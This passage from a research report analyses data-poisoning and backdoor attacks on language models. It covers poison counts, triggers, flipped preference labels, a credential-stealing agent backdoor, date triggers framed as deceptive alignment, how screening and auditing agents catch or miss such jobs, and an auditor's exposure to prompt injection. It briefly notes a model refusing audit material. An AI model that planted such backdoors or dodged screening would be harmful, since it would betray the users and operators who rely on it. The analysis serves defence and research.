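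The simplified model of refusals about 1987 suggests a reason. In that model, only prompts that contain the trigger can change the weight w that ties the trigger to the odd answer. Suppose that training goes through the data once in batches of 32, as it did for Llama. If a developer adds 99,000 clean examples, training takes many more steps, but each poisoned example still appears once in a batch of 32 and changes w by just as much. The total change in w therefore depends on the number of poisoned examples and the learning rate, not on their share of the data. A real network is more complicated because clean examples also change weights that the trigger uses.

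If this account is right, a lower learning rate should require more poisoned examples. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to a sixteenth, the number needed for 80% ASR did rise, from 20 to 90. That is a 4.5-fold increase, though the number would have risen sixteenfold if it were inversely proportional to the learning rate.

"Near-constant" is a fair description because dataset size does have a slight effect. The equation that the researchers fitted to their Llama results is

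ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^m)

where n is the size of the dataset and m the poison count. As m grows, 0.86^m shrinks towards zero, so the influence of n fades and ASR approaches 86% for a dataset of any size. To reach 80%, the equation requires about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000. For a fixed ASR, m grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is very slow growth indeed.

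The researchers warn that other equations would fit about as well. Their equation for GPT-3.5 Turbo predicts 80% ASR at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the 50 to 90 they give when describing the experiments. The equations show that dataset size has only a weak effect, but they don't reliably predict how many poisoned examples an attack needs.

In the Llama experiments, the data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless instructions. The dataset also contained harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, but there were always exactly as many of these as poisoned examples. The experiments therefore show that adding unrelated data does not make the poison less effective, but they did not test adding thousands of refusals, which would train the model to do the opposite on very similar prompts.

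The order of the data matters too. When all the poisoned examples came at the end of fine-tuning, the backdoor needed more of them after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. An attacker who contributes to a dataset can usually expect the trainer to shuffle it, which spreads out the poisoned examples and helps the attack.

### A higher threshold for an agent

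Pallakonda and colleagues ran a similar test on SilentCall, their credential-stealing backdoor. They trained Qwen3-4B 161 times, each time with 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 benign ones, and counted the backdoor as installed if the attack success rate was at least 90%.

No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations installed the backdoor, even when those conversations made up almost half of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned conversations. The researchers found no steady trend when they grouped the runs by poisoning rate instead. This supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, although the amount of benign data varied only fourfold, far less than the hundredfold range in the Llama experiments.

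Near the threshold, results depended heavily on the random seed. At one combination of poisoned and benign data, four runs that differed only in their seed ended with attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that the number of poisoned examples is too low.

The ratio of poisoned to benign data did, however, affect how often models made the malicious call without the trigger. Among models with an installed backdoor, 31 of 36 made the call on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger when poisoned conversations did not outnumber benign ones, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. In the simplified model, too few benign examples leave the general tendency b too high.

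Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the attacker must stay within a narrow range, using enough poison to install the backdoor but no more than the amount of benign data. This range is narrow only when the dataset is small. With 1,000 benign conversations there is almost no room, but with 100,000 the upper limit would hardly constrain an attacker. The upper limit matters mainly to a publisher or customer, since a contributor is unlikely to come near it.

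### The same count with different examples

A backdoor's success depends on which examples are poisoned as well as how many. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) changed only which examples they poisoned, keeping the model, clean data, trigger, target behaviour and poison count the same. Across three backdoors in LLaMA-3-8B, the attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

In the largest test of a backdoor that makes the model refuse, nine poisoned examples chosen at random gave an average attack success rate (ASR) of 20%, while nine well-chosen examples gave 80%. For a backdoor that makes the model output a destructive command, the figures were 29% and 69%. The gap was smaller for a backdoor that makes the model agree to harmful requests, where five random examples gave 34% and five well-chosen ones gave 58%.

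Vulnerability tests usually draw the poisoned examples at random, so they measure what a careless attacker would achieve. In a smaller version of the refusal test, with four poisoned examples among 200 clean ones, 82% of random sets had no effect, but the best set the researchers found reached 78%. A tester who tried five random sets would have a 37% chance (0.82 to the fifth power) of seeing them all fail, and might conclude that four examples are harmless. Muhamed and colleagues argue that a claim about vulnerability should specify how much effort the attacker put into optimisation. A test report could state how many sets the testers tried and give the worst result alongside the average.

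An attacker may not need to know which model the victim will train, because the benefit of selecting examples for one model carries over to others to some extent, though not dependably. The researchers tested sets of examples selected for LLaMA-3-8B on nine other models. The selected sets beat random ones on six of the nine for the refusal and compliance backdoors, but on only four for the destructive command.

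The spread is unlikely to be as wide at higher counts. Muhamed and colleagues deliberately used the smallest counts that had any noticeable effect, two to nine examples, where the choice of each one matters most. Among 250 randomly generated documents, strong and weak ones would probably mostly average out. But the attacks that failed with 100 documents in Souly and colleagues' work and with fewer than 750 conversations in SilentCall used poison that nobody had selected for strength, so neither number is a safe limit against a more careful attacker.

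In *Pick Your Poison*, ASR fell to 0% when the researchers doubled the clean data and kept the same poisoned examples. This seems to contradict the idea of a constant count, but the main experiments used full-batch training, in which every update averages over the entire dataset. Doubling the clean data therefore roughly halved the weight of each poisoned example in every update, without adding updates. When the researchers trained on the same data in small batches, as developers normally do, ASR was as high as 71% on some seeds. This is consistent with the argument about batches, and suggests that a near-constant count depends partly on the ordinary practice of taking more training steps when there is more data.

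### Almost no effect at the lowest rates

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest study to reconcile with the idea that the same small number of poisoned examples is always enough. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data, then turned each model into an agent through several stages of clean training. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. They let the agent try each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once, which is a much more lenient measure than the ASR in the other studies.

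They used two kinds of trigger, a rare string of characters and a file path containing a particular company's name. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, the path trigger worked on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters. Far smaller amounts of poison did almost nothing:

| Poisoned documents | Runs | Prompts on which the command appeared in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5 | 0% in every run |
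| 2,500 | 4 | 0%, 0%, 0.1% and 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 3 | 0.6%, 0.8% and 20.8% |

Hu and colleagues stress that the backdoor persisted with 2,500 documents, a rate of 0.0005% in their largest dataset. Their evidence is the 1.4% result from one run of the 4-billion-parameter model. The effect is probably real, because the command never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, but the command appeared in only 0.07% of individual attempts.

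Hu and colleagues' 250 documents were much shorter than the 250 in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Judging by the poisoning rates, they averaged about 200 tokens, roughly an eighth of the length. Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents are a closer match, with about 500,000 tokens in total against 420,000 for Souly and colleagues' 250. Yet a similar amount of poisoned text reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments and had little or no effect in Hu and colleagues'.

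The two studies also tested their models at different stages. Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish straight after pretraining, whereas Hu and colleagues' main results come after all the clean training that followed. Hu and colleagues' models rarely produced the command before that training either, but they had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the small doses never planted the backdoor or later training removed it.

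These experiments can neither confirm nor refute a constant count, because results varied greatly between runs. With 50,000 poisoned documents, models of increasing size gave 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, but each figure comes from one run. The 20.8% came from a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and three other runs of that size, with about ten times as many poisoned documents in a larger dataset, gave between 0.3% and 9.4%. The experiments do show that 250 documents are not enough for every behaviour.

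### Are larger models easier to poison?

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, compared 24 models and concluded that larger ones are more susceptible. Souly and colleagues regard their results as consistent with this. Their largest models learned the backdoor from the same 250 documents as the smallest, despite being trained on far more clean text. The larger models must therefore have learned more from each poisoned document if clean text dilutes poison even slightly. Without any dilution, the result doesn't show whether size affects susceptibility.

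In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues separate the two factors better by training all three model sizes on the same amount of text with the same share of poison. With the path trigger, success rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. These are averages over three runs, and the ranges for the two smaller models overlap. With the rare-string trigger, success also rose with model size but was much lower, going from 2.1% to 10.5%.

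Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned Kimi-K2.5, the largest model in any of these studies at a trillion parameters, on two poisoned examples and 200 clean ones. Random pairs of poisoned examples gave an average ASR of 16%, and the best pair they found gave 72%. The researchers note that such a small count fits the idea that larger models need less poison, but the evidence is only suggestive because they did not run the same test on a small model.

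### What "near-constant" means

The evidence best supports a narrow claim that, for one behaviour, one trigger and one training method, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs hardly changes as the amount of unrelated clean data grows. Souly and colleagues tested this by varying the amount of clean data by a factor of 100 in fine-tuning and about 40 in pretraining, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The result could plausibly extend to much larger models and datasets, but this is untested.

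No single number applies to all backdoors. The German-language backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo took 50 to 90 examples, and SilentCall took about 1,000. The two experiments used different models, learning rates and definitions of success, so the gap can't be attributed to the difficulty of the behaviour alone, though a tool call with a hidden purpose seems harder to learn than a change of language.

The number of poisoned examples means little without the number of training passes and the learning rate. The GPT-3.5 Turbo runs went through the data once and SilentCall's training went through it twice, but the largest tests in *Pick Your Poison* went through it 100 times. Over 100 passes, nine poisoned examples amount to 900 exposures, not far from the 1,500 that a model gets from two passes through 750 SilentCall conversations.

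The success of an attack through the public web depends on how many poisoned documents end up in the training data, which may be far fewer than the number published. If a developer's filters remove 90% of them, an attacker who needs 250 must publish 2,500. If the filters remove 99%, the attacker must publish 25,000. Even imperfect filtering therefore makes an attack harder. A larger dataset gives little protection by itself, and it makes manual checks less useful. If a dataset of 1,000 records contains 50 poisoned ones, a reviewer who reads 100 at random will find about five. If the same 50 are in a dataset of 100,000, the reviewer will probably find none.

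## What can the operator of a fine-tuning service check?

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers has much more information than a reviewer who reads 100 random records. It has the whole training file and the model before and after training, and it can often see how people use the fine-tuned model. But it doesn't know the trigger, and it may not know what the customer wants the model for.

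### From upload to deployment

OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a typical hosted job. The customer uploads a file of at least ten example conversations and chooses a base model. OpenAI trains the model, tests it and offers it to the customer through the same interface as its other models.

The operator can check the dataset before training starts. Microsoft does this for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, according to its page *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. Software looks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds any above a set level of severity, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories.

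During training, the operator can watch the training loss, which Microsoft (2026) also shows to customers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, where a grader scores the model's answers, Microsoft also evaluates each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. A falling loss shows that the model is learning from the training file, but learning the poisoned records lowers the loss too.

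The finished model then goes through safety tests. OpenAI tests it in 13 categories, including hate, violence and advice on illegal acts, and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and stores only the verdict. OpenAI saves a checkpoint after each pass through the data and lets the customer use the last three, so an operator may have three models to test for each job.

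Like other ordinary safety tests, these are better at exposing safety alignment drift than backdoors. They can also miss harms outside the categories they cover. SilentCall, the agent that secretly uploaded its user's credentials, might pass even if every test prompt included its trigger date, because the tests check for harmful text and SilentCall did its harm through a tool call.

After deployment, the operator can examine real prompts and answers. Microsoft screens both in real time for some of the models it hosts, if content filtering is on. This is the only stage at which the operator is sure to encounter the trigger, if somebody uses it.

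### When the customer is the attacker, and when the customer is the victim

Customers who poison their own files harm their users or outsiders. But a customer can also be the victim, for example after buying a dataset to which someone else added poisoned records. This harms the customer's own business and users. The furniture shop, for instance, would have to handle complaints about an assistant it had trained on such a dataset.

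An honest customer wants the check to succeed and can explain odd records, accept a delay and delete whatever the operator finds, so the operator should tell them as much as possible. An attacker could use the same explanation to prepare a second attempt. The file alone may not show which kind of customer sent it, so the operator has to choose one policy for both. OpenAI and Microsoft both tell customers which categories failed, which is enough for an honest customer to start looking for the problem.

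### Which services are still open

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. According to OpenAI, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers cannot create new jobs from 6 January 2027.

Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI shuts down the models they are based on, which for most of them is soon. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both shut down on 14 January 2027, so a customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 just before the fine-tuning deadline can use the new model for about a week. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, an earlier version of the schedule, set 23 October 2026 as the last day for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model Souly and colleagues used in their experiments.

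OpenAI gave a commercial reason for shutting down self-serve fine-tuning. It told developers by email that newer models follow instructions better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", leaving fewer uses for fine-tuning. Sawers (2026) quotes the email in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, an article for the software company Tessl. The passages he quotes do not mention security.

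Microsoft still offers fine-tuning, with restrictions that depend on the model. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026) promised that existing customers could train those two models until at least the end of September 2026. New training on the GPT-4.1 family can continue until Microsoft retires the base models, which it currently lists for 14 October 2026. Microsoft (2026) also offers reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, but only to customers it admits. In late 2025 Microsoft added open-weight models such as Qwen3 32B, whose weights anyone can download.

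According to Sawers, Google offered fine-tuning of Gemini through its Vertex AI service in May 2026, and Amazon offered fine-tuning of Claude through Bedrock, but he does not describe the safeguards of either service. Microsoft's page describes checks only for the three OpenAI models it names, so it is not evidence that Microsoft applies the same checks to Qwen3.

### Why screening records one at a time has a limit

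Suppose the furniture shop sells a sofa in five colours and uploads a file of 1,000 questions and answers, in which 50 customers mention that they have a cat. The answers would recommend the blue sofa to about ten of those 50 in an unaltered file, but to all 50 in an altered one, while customers without cats would still get a mixture of colours. A model trained on the altered file will tend to recommend blue to every cat owner.

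No single record in the altered file is wrong, since blue is a reasonable sofa colour for a cat owner. If a screen that judges each record separately rejects blue sofas for cat owners, it also rejects about ten records from the honest file. If it accepts those ten, there is no basis for rejecting the other 40 in the altered file. The two files differ only in the share of cat-owner records with blue sofas, 100% instead of 20%, which cannot be seen from any one record.

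A link between cats and blue sofas is harmless, but a file that linked a customer's nationality to expensive loans in the same way would teach the model to discriminate, even though each loan offer might be defensible by itself.

Researchers have got harmful training data past commercial screening in published tests, including some described in a policy brief for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

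Screening is still useful, because many attacks put the harm in individual records. Every poisoned conversation in SilentCall contained the credential upload, so a screen able to recognize harmful tool calls could flag it without comparing records. A filter for hate and violence would probably miss it, so the choice of categories can matter as much as the limit itself.

An operator could look for associations across the training file by counting how often each feature of the questions occurs with each feature of the answers. With 2,000 features on each side, there are four million pairs to count, and many will be closely linked for good reasons. In a furniture shop's file, for example, questions about beds will usually have answers that mention beds. Statistical filters can find unusual patterns, but someone still has to judge which make sense for the shop.

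### Auditing the whole job

A language model can provide some of that judgement. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent access to the training file, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and asked it to rate the fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions but no special training. The researchers chose it over the larger Opus 4 because Opus 4's safeguards made it refuse some of the material.

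The agent could use its tools in any order:

- It could read individual training records, or get a summary of the whole file from other models that read it in pieces.
- It could put the same question to both models and compare the answers.
- It could run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either as written or adapted to something it had noticed in the data.
- It could write and run Python code.

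Adapting the requests to the training data is the most important part of the design, because many of the harmful models refused the ordinary benchmark requests and complied only when a request resembled that data, for example by including a trigger. An auditor that has read the training file can guess what such a request should look like. This gives it a large advantage over a tester who has only the finished model and must search for an unknown trigger. In one audit of a backdoored model, the agent identified the exact trigger and described its effect in its report.

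The researchers tested the agent on 13 models, eight adversarial and five benign, that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. The benign models included one trained on Kashmiri, a low-resource language, and one trained on insecure code written for teaching. With each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, making 160 audits of adversarial models and 100 of benign ones. A job counted as adversarial if its score reached a threshold, and raising the threshold reduced both false positives and detections.

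The table gives the share of adversarial audits that the agent caught at three false-positive rates.

| What the auditor could use | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training records | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Records and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
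| Records, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summary and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Records and questions, with a super-agent | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

At a 1% false positive rate, 90 of the 160 adversarial audits (56.2%) detected the attack, and every attack was detected at least once. The detection rate was lowest for a model whose training data contained no readable hint of the harm.

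The 1% false-positive rate reflects one false positive in only 100 benign audits. Raising the threshold enough to avoid it would have eliminated 80 of the agent's 90 detections. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same audits they used to measure performance, so an operator who fixed a threshold in advance might do worse.

The super-agent is steadier. It reads the reports of ten separate audits, can consult their full transcripts and investigate further, and then gives its own score. It caught 49.4% of adversarial jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. But if the true false-positive rate were 3%, 100 independent audits would still produce no false positives about 5% of the time. These audits were not independent, because they repeatedly covered the same five benign models, which are a small sample of what honest customers upload.

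Some of the false positives had a real basis. The Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very helpful or coherent. Fine-tuning had apparently weakened its safeguards unintentionally. An operator might well want to know about such a model, but a customer whose job is blocked as malicious could fairly complain. A determined auditor can also jailbreak an ordinary model and then blame the fine-tuning. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original helps because it can show that a weakness existed before training and was not caused by the customer.

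Even with a 1% false-positive rate, most flagged customers would be honest if attacks are rare. Suppose a service runs 10,000 jobs, ten of them malicious. An auditor with the headline performance would flag about six of the ten and about 100 honest jobs, so roughly 95% of the flagged customers would be innocent. It is therefore better to have a person review a flagged job than to ban the customer automatically. Human review costs money, and so do the audits, which take about 20 turns each, or ten times that with a super-agent.

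The experiment also provides little evidence about backdoors that do something other than make a model answer harmful requests, because the researchers confirmed all eight attacks with the harmful-request benchmark and the auditing agent had the same benchmark as a tool. An agent like SilentCall, or an assistant that refuses questions about 1987, would be a different test. Egler and colleagues expect that triggers based on meaning could escape their auditor. A topic or an emotional tone is harder to spot in a file than a strange repeated string.

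The auditor also has to read text that an attacker may have written, which exposes it to prompt injection. The researchers failed to distract it this way, but they don't rule out that a more skilled attacker could. The other checks are still worth keeping. In experiments by Li and colleagues, defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another.

### Limiting access and watching use

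An operator can also restrict who gets to fine-tune. Microsoft's restrictions on GPT-5 have this effect, and so does OpenAI's closing of its service to new customers, whatever its purpose. Identity checks would make it harder for a customer banned for an attack to return under another name. Neither measure helps an honest customer with a poisoned dataset, who would pass any identity check.

Access limits shut out researchers, as well as small firms and individuals who have done nothing wrong. Souly and colleagues and Egler and colleagues both ran experiments through OpenAI's public interface that a new team can no longer repeat there. Customers who leave hosted services can still fine-tune open-weight models on their own computers, where no operator checks anything. Limits therefore protect a company's closed models but may do little to reduce the number of poisoned models overall.

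Screening already causes trouble for honest customers. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Ayala (2025) describes a classifier whose training data Microsoft rejected for violent content. The flagged records were essential to the classifier. Ayala's organisation had permission to change the content filters on deployed models, but that permission did not cover the training checks.

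OpenAI's customers have reported similar problems on its developer forum. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer says that OpenAI rejected a harmless file as unsafe without a useful explanation. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer says that they repeated an earlier job with the same data and settings, and the new model failed tests that the first one had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to fix the problem. These are the customers' own accounts, and they don't show how common such errors are.

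The drawback of monitoring use is the loss of privacy. Microsoft promises to protect customers' prompts and the models' responses as it does their documents and email. A filter that checks each exchange without storing it fits this promise fairly well. But like a screen that checks one training record at a time, it misses patterns that only appear across many examples. To notice that an assistant recommends the blue sofa to every cat owner, the operator would have to keep many customers' conversations and compare them.

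## How can manipulated feedback plant a trigger?

An attacker can poison preference data by changing only the judgements, so a content filter finds nothing unusual in the text. Even harmful text is normal in this data, because developers collect harmful requests and answers to teach the reward model to give such answers low scores.

### From one comparison to a changed model

Let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. Developers usually train this model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

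P(chosen answer wins) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose someone asks the furniture shop's assistant for another customer's home address, and an annotator must choose between a refusal and an answer that gives the address. The reward model already scores the refusal 2 points higher. If an honest annotator chooses the refusal, the formula gives that choice a probability of σ(2) = 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If an attacker flips the label, the recorded choice has a probability of σ(−2) = 0.12, and the loss is 2.13. The difference in loss always equals the gap between the scores, here 2. The gradient on the scores is also about seven times as large for the flipped pair, because it is proportional to the probability the model gave to the answer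 that was not chosen (0.88 against 0.12).

If the flipped pairs have nothing in common, the reward model can reduce their loss only by becoming less sure about refusals in general, and the honest pairs push the other way. A shared trigger makes a better solution possible. Both answers follow the same prompt, so a bonus that the trigger added to every answer would cancel in the subtraction. The trigger has to reverse the judgement instead. Let h be 1 for the answer that reveals the address and 0 for the refusal, and let t be 1 if the prompt contains the trigger:

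r = −2h + w·t·h

At w = 0, the refusal scores 2 higher than the harmful answer on every prompt. If training raises w to 4, the refusal still scores 2 higher on ordinary prompts, but the harmful answer scores 2 higher on prompts with the trigger. The loss on the flipped pair falls back to 0.13, and the loss on the unflipped pairs doesn't change.

So far only the reward model has changed. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, π, to maximise

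average of r(x, y) − β·KL(π, π_ref)

Here π_ref is the language model as it was before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty stops the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. The best possible balance between reward and penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

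π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

The new model's behaviour therefore still depends on the old model's. Suppose the old model revealed the address 1% of the time and otherwise refused, and the poisoned reward model scores the harmful answer 2 points higher than the refusal when the trigger is present. With β = 1, the chance of the harmful answer rises only to 7%. With β = 0.5 it rises to 36%, and with β = 0.2 to more than 99%.

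Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Rearranging the last formula expresses the reward as β·log(π/π_ref), plus a term that is the same for both answers and cancels. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

loss = −log σ(β·[log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))])

In DPO, a flipped label directly trains the language model to raise the probability of the harmful answer relative to the refusal, because there is no separate reward model. Training starts with π equal to π_ref, so every pair, flipped or not, begins with a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Flipped pairs have a higher loss than honest ones only after the model has begun to learn from the honest pairs.

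### A malicious annotator

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested the whole attack, from dishonest labels to a changed language model. The attacker is one of the annotators a developer pays to compare answers. In the process Rando and Tramèr copied, each annotator writes a prompt, receives two generated answers and marks the less harmful one. The attacker cannot write the answers, but writes harmful requests that end in a secret word and marks the more harmful answer as the less harmful one. The aim is to make the finished model comply with any harmful request that contains the secret word.

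Collecting new comparisons would have cost too much, so the researchers altered a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. They added the secret word to some of the prompts and swapped the labels for those prompts. They then trained reward models from LLaMA-2 and measured how often each one scored the harmless answer higher.

| Share of comparisons poisoned | 7B reward model, no trigger | 7B reward model, trigger | 13B reward model, trigger |
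|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Poisoning 212 comparisons, 0.5% of the data, lowered accuracy on triggered prompts below 50%, the level of chance. Accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall. A model that is right 73% of the time would be right 27% of the time if it reversed every judgement, so the reversal was almost complete with 5% of the data poisoned. This explains why poisoning more had little further effect. Six other trigger strings, one of them a single token, worked about as well.

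The language model was much harder to corrupt. The researchers used the poisoned reward models to train 7B and 13B language models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They then tested each model on 224 prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. The backdoor appeared in both sizes only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, roughly 2,100 conversations, although it also appeared at 3% if training went through the prompts twice or if all the poison concerned one topic, murder. The single-topic backdoor worked well on murder but spread little to other harmful subjects.

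Several things probably contribute to this resistance. During reinforcement learning, the attacker no longer labels anything. The language model writes its own answers, and it can be rewarded for a harmful answer only if it happens to produce one. The researchers reused the same prompts in both stages, so poisoning more prompts gives the model more chances to do so. At low poisoning rates, the reward model often ranked the harmful answer only slightly higher, and by the formula for the ideal balance, a small reward gap does little to overcome a strong habit of refusing. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF has to tolerate a good deal of label noise because honest annotators often disagree, and that this tolerance may protect it from some poison.

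The 5% threshold comes from a setting that favoured the attacker in some respects. The researchers assumed that nobody checks the labels. They also left the poisoned conversations in the earlier SFT data, which should have helped the model learn the backdoor, though they report that the attack works without this. The setting also limited the attacker, who flipped labels on existing answers and could not adapt the prompts to the model under attack.

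Two of their conclusions need qualifying. They infer that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees, because two passes at 3% were less effective than one pass at 5%. But they never varied the size of the dataset, so the runs can't separate rate from count, and repeating a prompt is not the same as adding a new one. They also found that SFT on the same poisoned data did not produce a backdoor that worked on unseen requests, and attributed the generalisation to reinforcement learning. Souly and colleagues later produced a trigger for harmful compliance with SFT alone, so this difference does not hold for every model and dataset.

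### Giving the language model a head start

An attacker who publishes a preference dataset can write the answers as well as the labels. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make models mention a chosen entity, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, favourably or unfavourably. They ran 24 attacks, covering six entities, two sentiments and two datasets. In each, they added 1% to 5% new pairs, in which the preferred answer usually mentioned the entity in the intended tone. The attacks used no trigger, so they are poisoning without a backdoor, and the finished models sometimes mentioned the entity when answering unrelated questions.

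On one dataset, a clean reward model scored the planted answers higher than the original good ones in 22% of comparisons, while the poisoned reward models did so in 88%. Accuracy on the ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72%, as in Rando and Tramèr's experiment.

For reinforcement learning, the team used best-of-N, in which the language model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the language model trains on the selected answers. They repeated this three times. They called an attack successful if the share of answers with the entity in the right tone kept rising and reached at least 10%, and 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. Criticism was harder to plant than praise, for which the entity appeared in at least 95% of the top-ranked answers in ten of the twelve cases.

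The failures support the idea that a language model must already produce the target behaviour sometimes before the reward model can amplify it. The researchers had also put the planted answers into the SFT data, and every attack worked if the model mentioned the entity in the right tone in more than 5.3% of its answers after SFT. At that rate, a batch of 32 answers has about an 83% chance of containing at least one that the reward model can reinforce, compared with 28% at a rate of 1%. Poisoning both stages may be why 1% of the pairs was enough on the larger dataset, while Rando and Tramèr needed 5%. The target behaviour was also much easier to produce, since most models will readily mention a soft drink but have learned not to assist with a murder.

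### Poisoning without a reward model

DPO removes the stage that resisted Rando and Tramèr's attack. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to test 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one set of attacks, they poisoned 3% of the preference pairs so that a trigger would make the model mention a brand or a political subject. In the other, they poisoned 5% so that a trigger would make the model's answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty. The trigger was a short everyday question at the end of the prompt.

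The researchers measured the first kind of attack by how much more often a triggered model named the target than an unpoisoned one did. Averaged over four targets, the increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B to 82 in Qwen-1.5-14B. Without the trigger, most models stayed within two points of the unpoisoned rate. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase rose from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion, while in the Yi family the larger model was more resistant. The second kind of attack reduced helpfulness in every model, by 21 to 58 points on the researchers' scale, but honesty never fell by more than 12 points.

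The wording of the trigger mattered at least as much as the choice of model. Llama-3-8B mentioned Tesla about 6 points more often than normal when the trigger was the everyday question, and 94 points more often when it was a phrase unrelated to the rest of the prompt. This fits the earlier argument for rare triggers.

Fu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a curve to the results. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla it is

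log f = 143.37·p − 7.41

where f is the frequency of the target and p the poisoning rate. They take this relationship as a sign that even a minimal amount of poison can have a substantial effect. The equation points the other way. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about four, so the first few steps start from almost nothing. At 0.1% the predicted frequency is 0.07%, at 1% it is 0.25%, at 3% it is 4.5%, and only at 5% does it reach 79%. For this model and target, a small amount of poison did very little. As in most of these experiments, the total amount of data stayed fixed, so the curve says nothing about count against rate.

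*PoisonBench* also includes the test that SilentCall lacked, using a date trigger and years outside the training data. The poisoned pairs stated the year as 2024 or 2025, and the clean ones stated it as 2022 or 2023. Llama-3-8B scored about 63 for helpfulness when the year was 2020 to 2023 and about 27 when it was 2024 or 2025. With 2026 and 2027, which were not in the training data, it scored 28 and 32. Qwen-1.5-14B behaved the same way. Both models had learned something like "2024 or later" rather than two separate strings. The researchers present this as a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and differently once in use. The result shows that a model can learn a boundary between the two periods, but the attackers supplied both the boundary and the bad behaviour, so nothing suggests that the models had any aim of their own to conceal.

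Changing the training algorithm helped a little. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO designed to reduce overfitting, cut the average damage on Llama-2-7B from 30 points to 23, but it also changed the model's behaviour more when the trigger was absent. Robust DPO, which is designed to handle wrong labels, reduced the damage only to 29. A likely reason is that such methods are designed for random errors, while an attacker's errors all coincide with the trigger.

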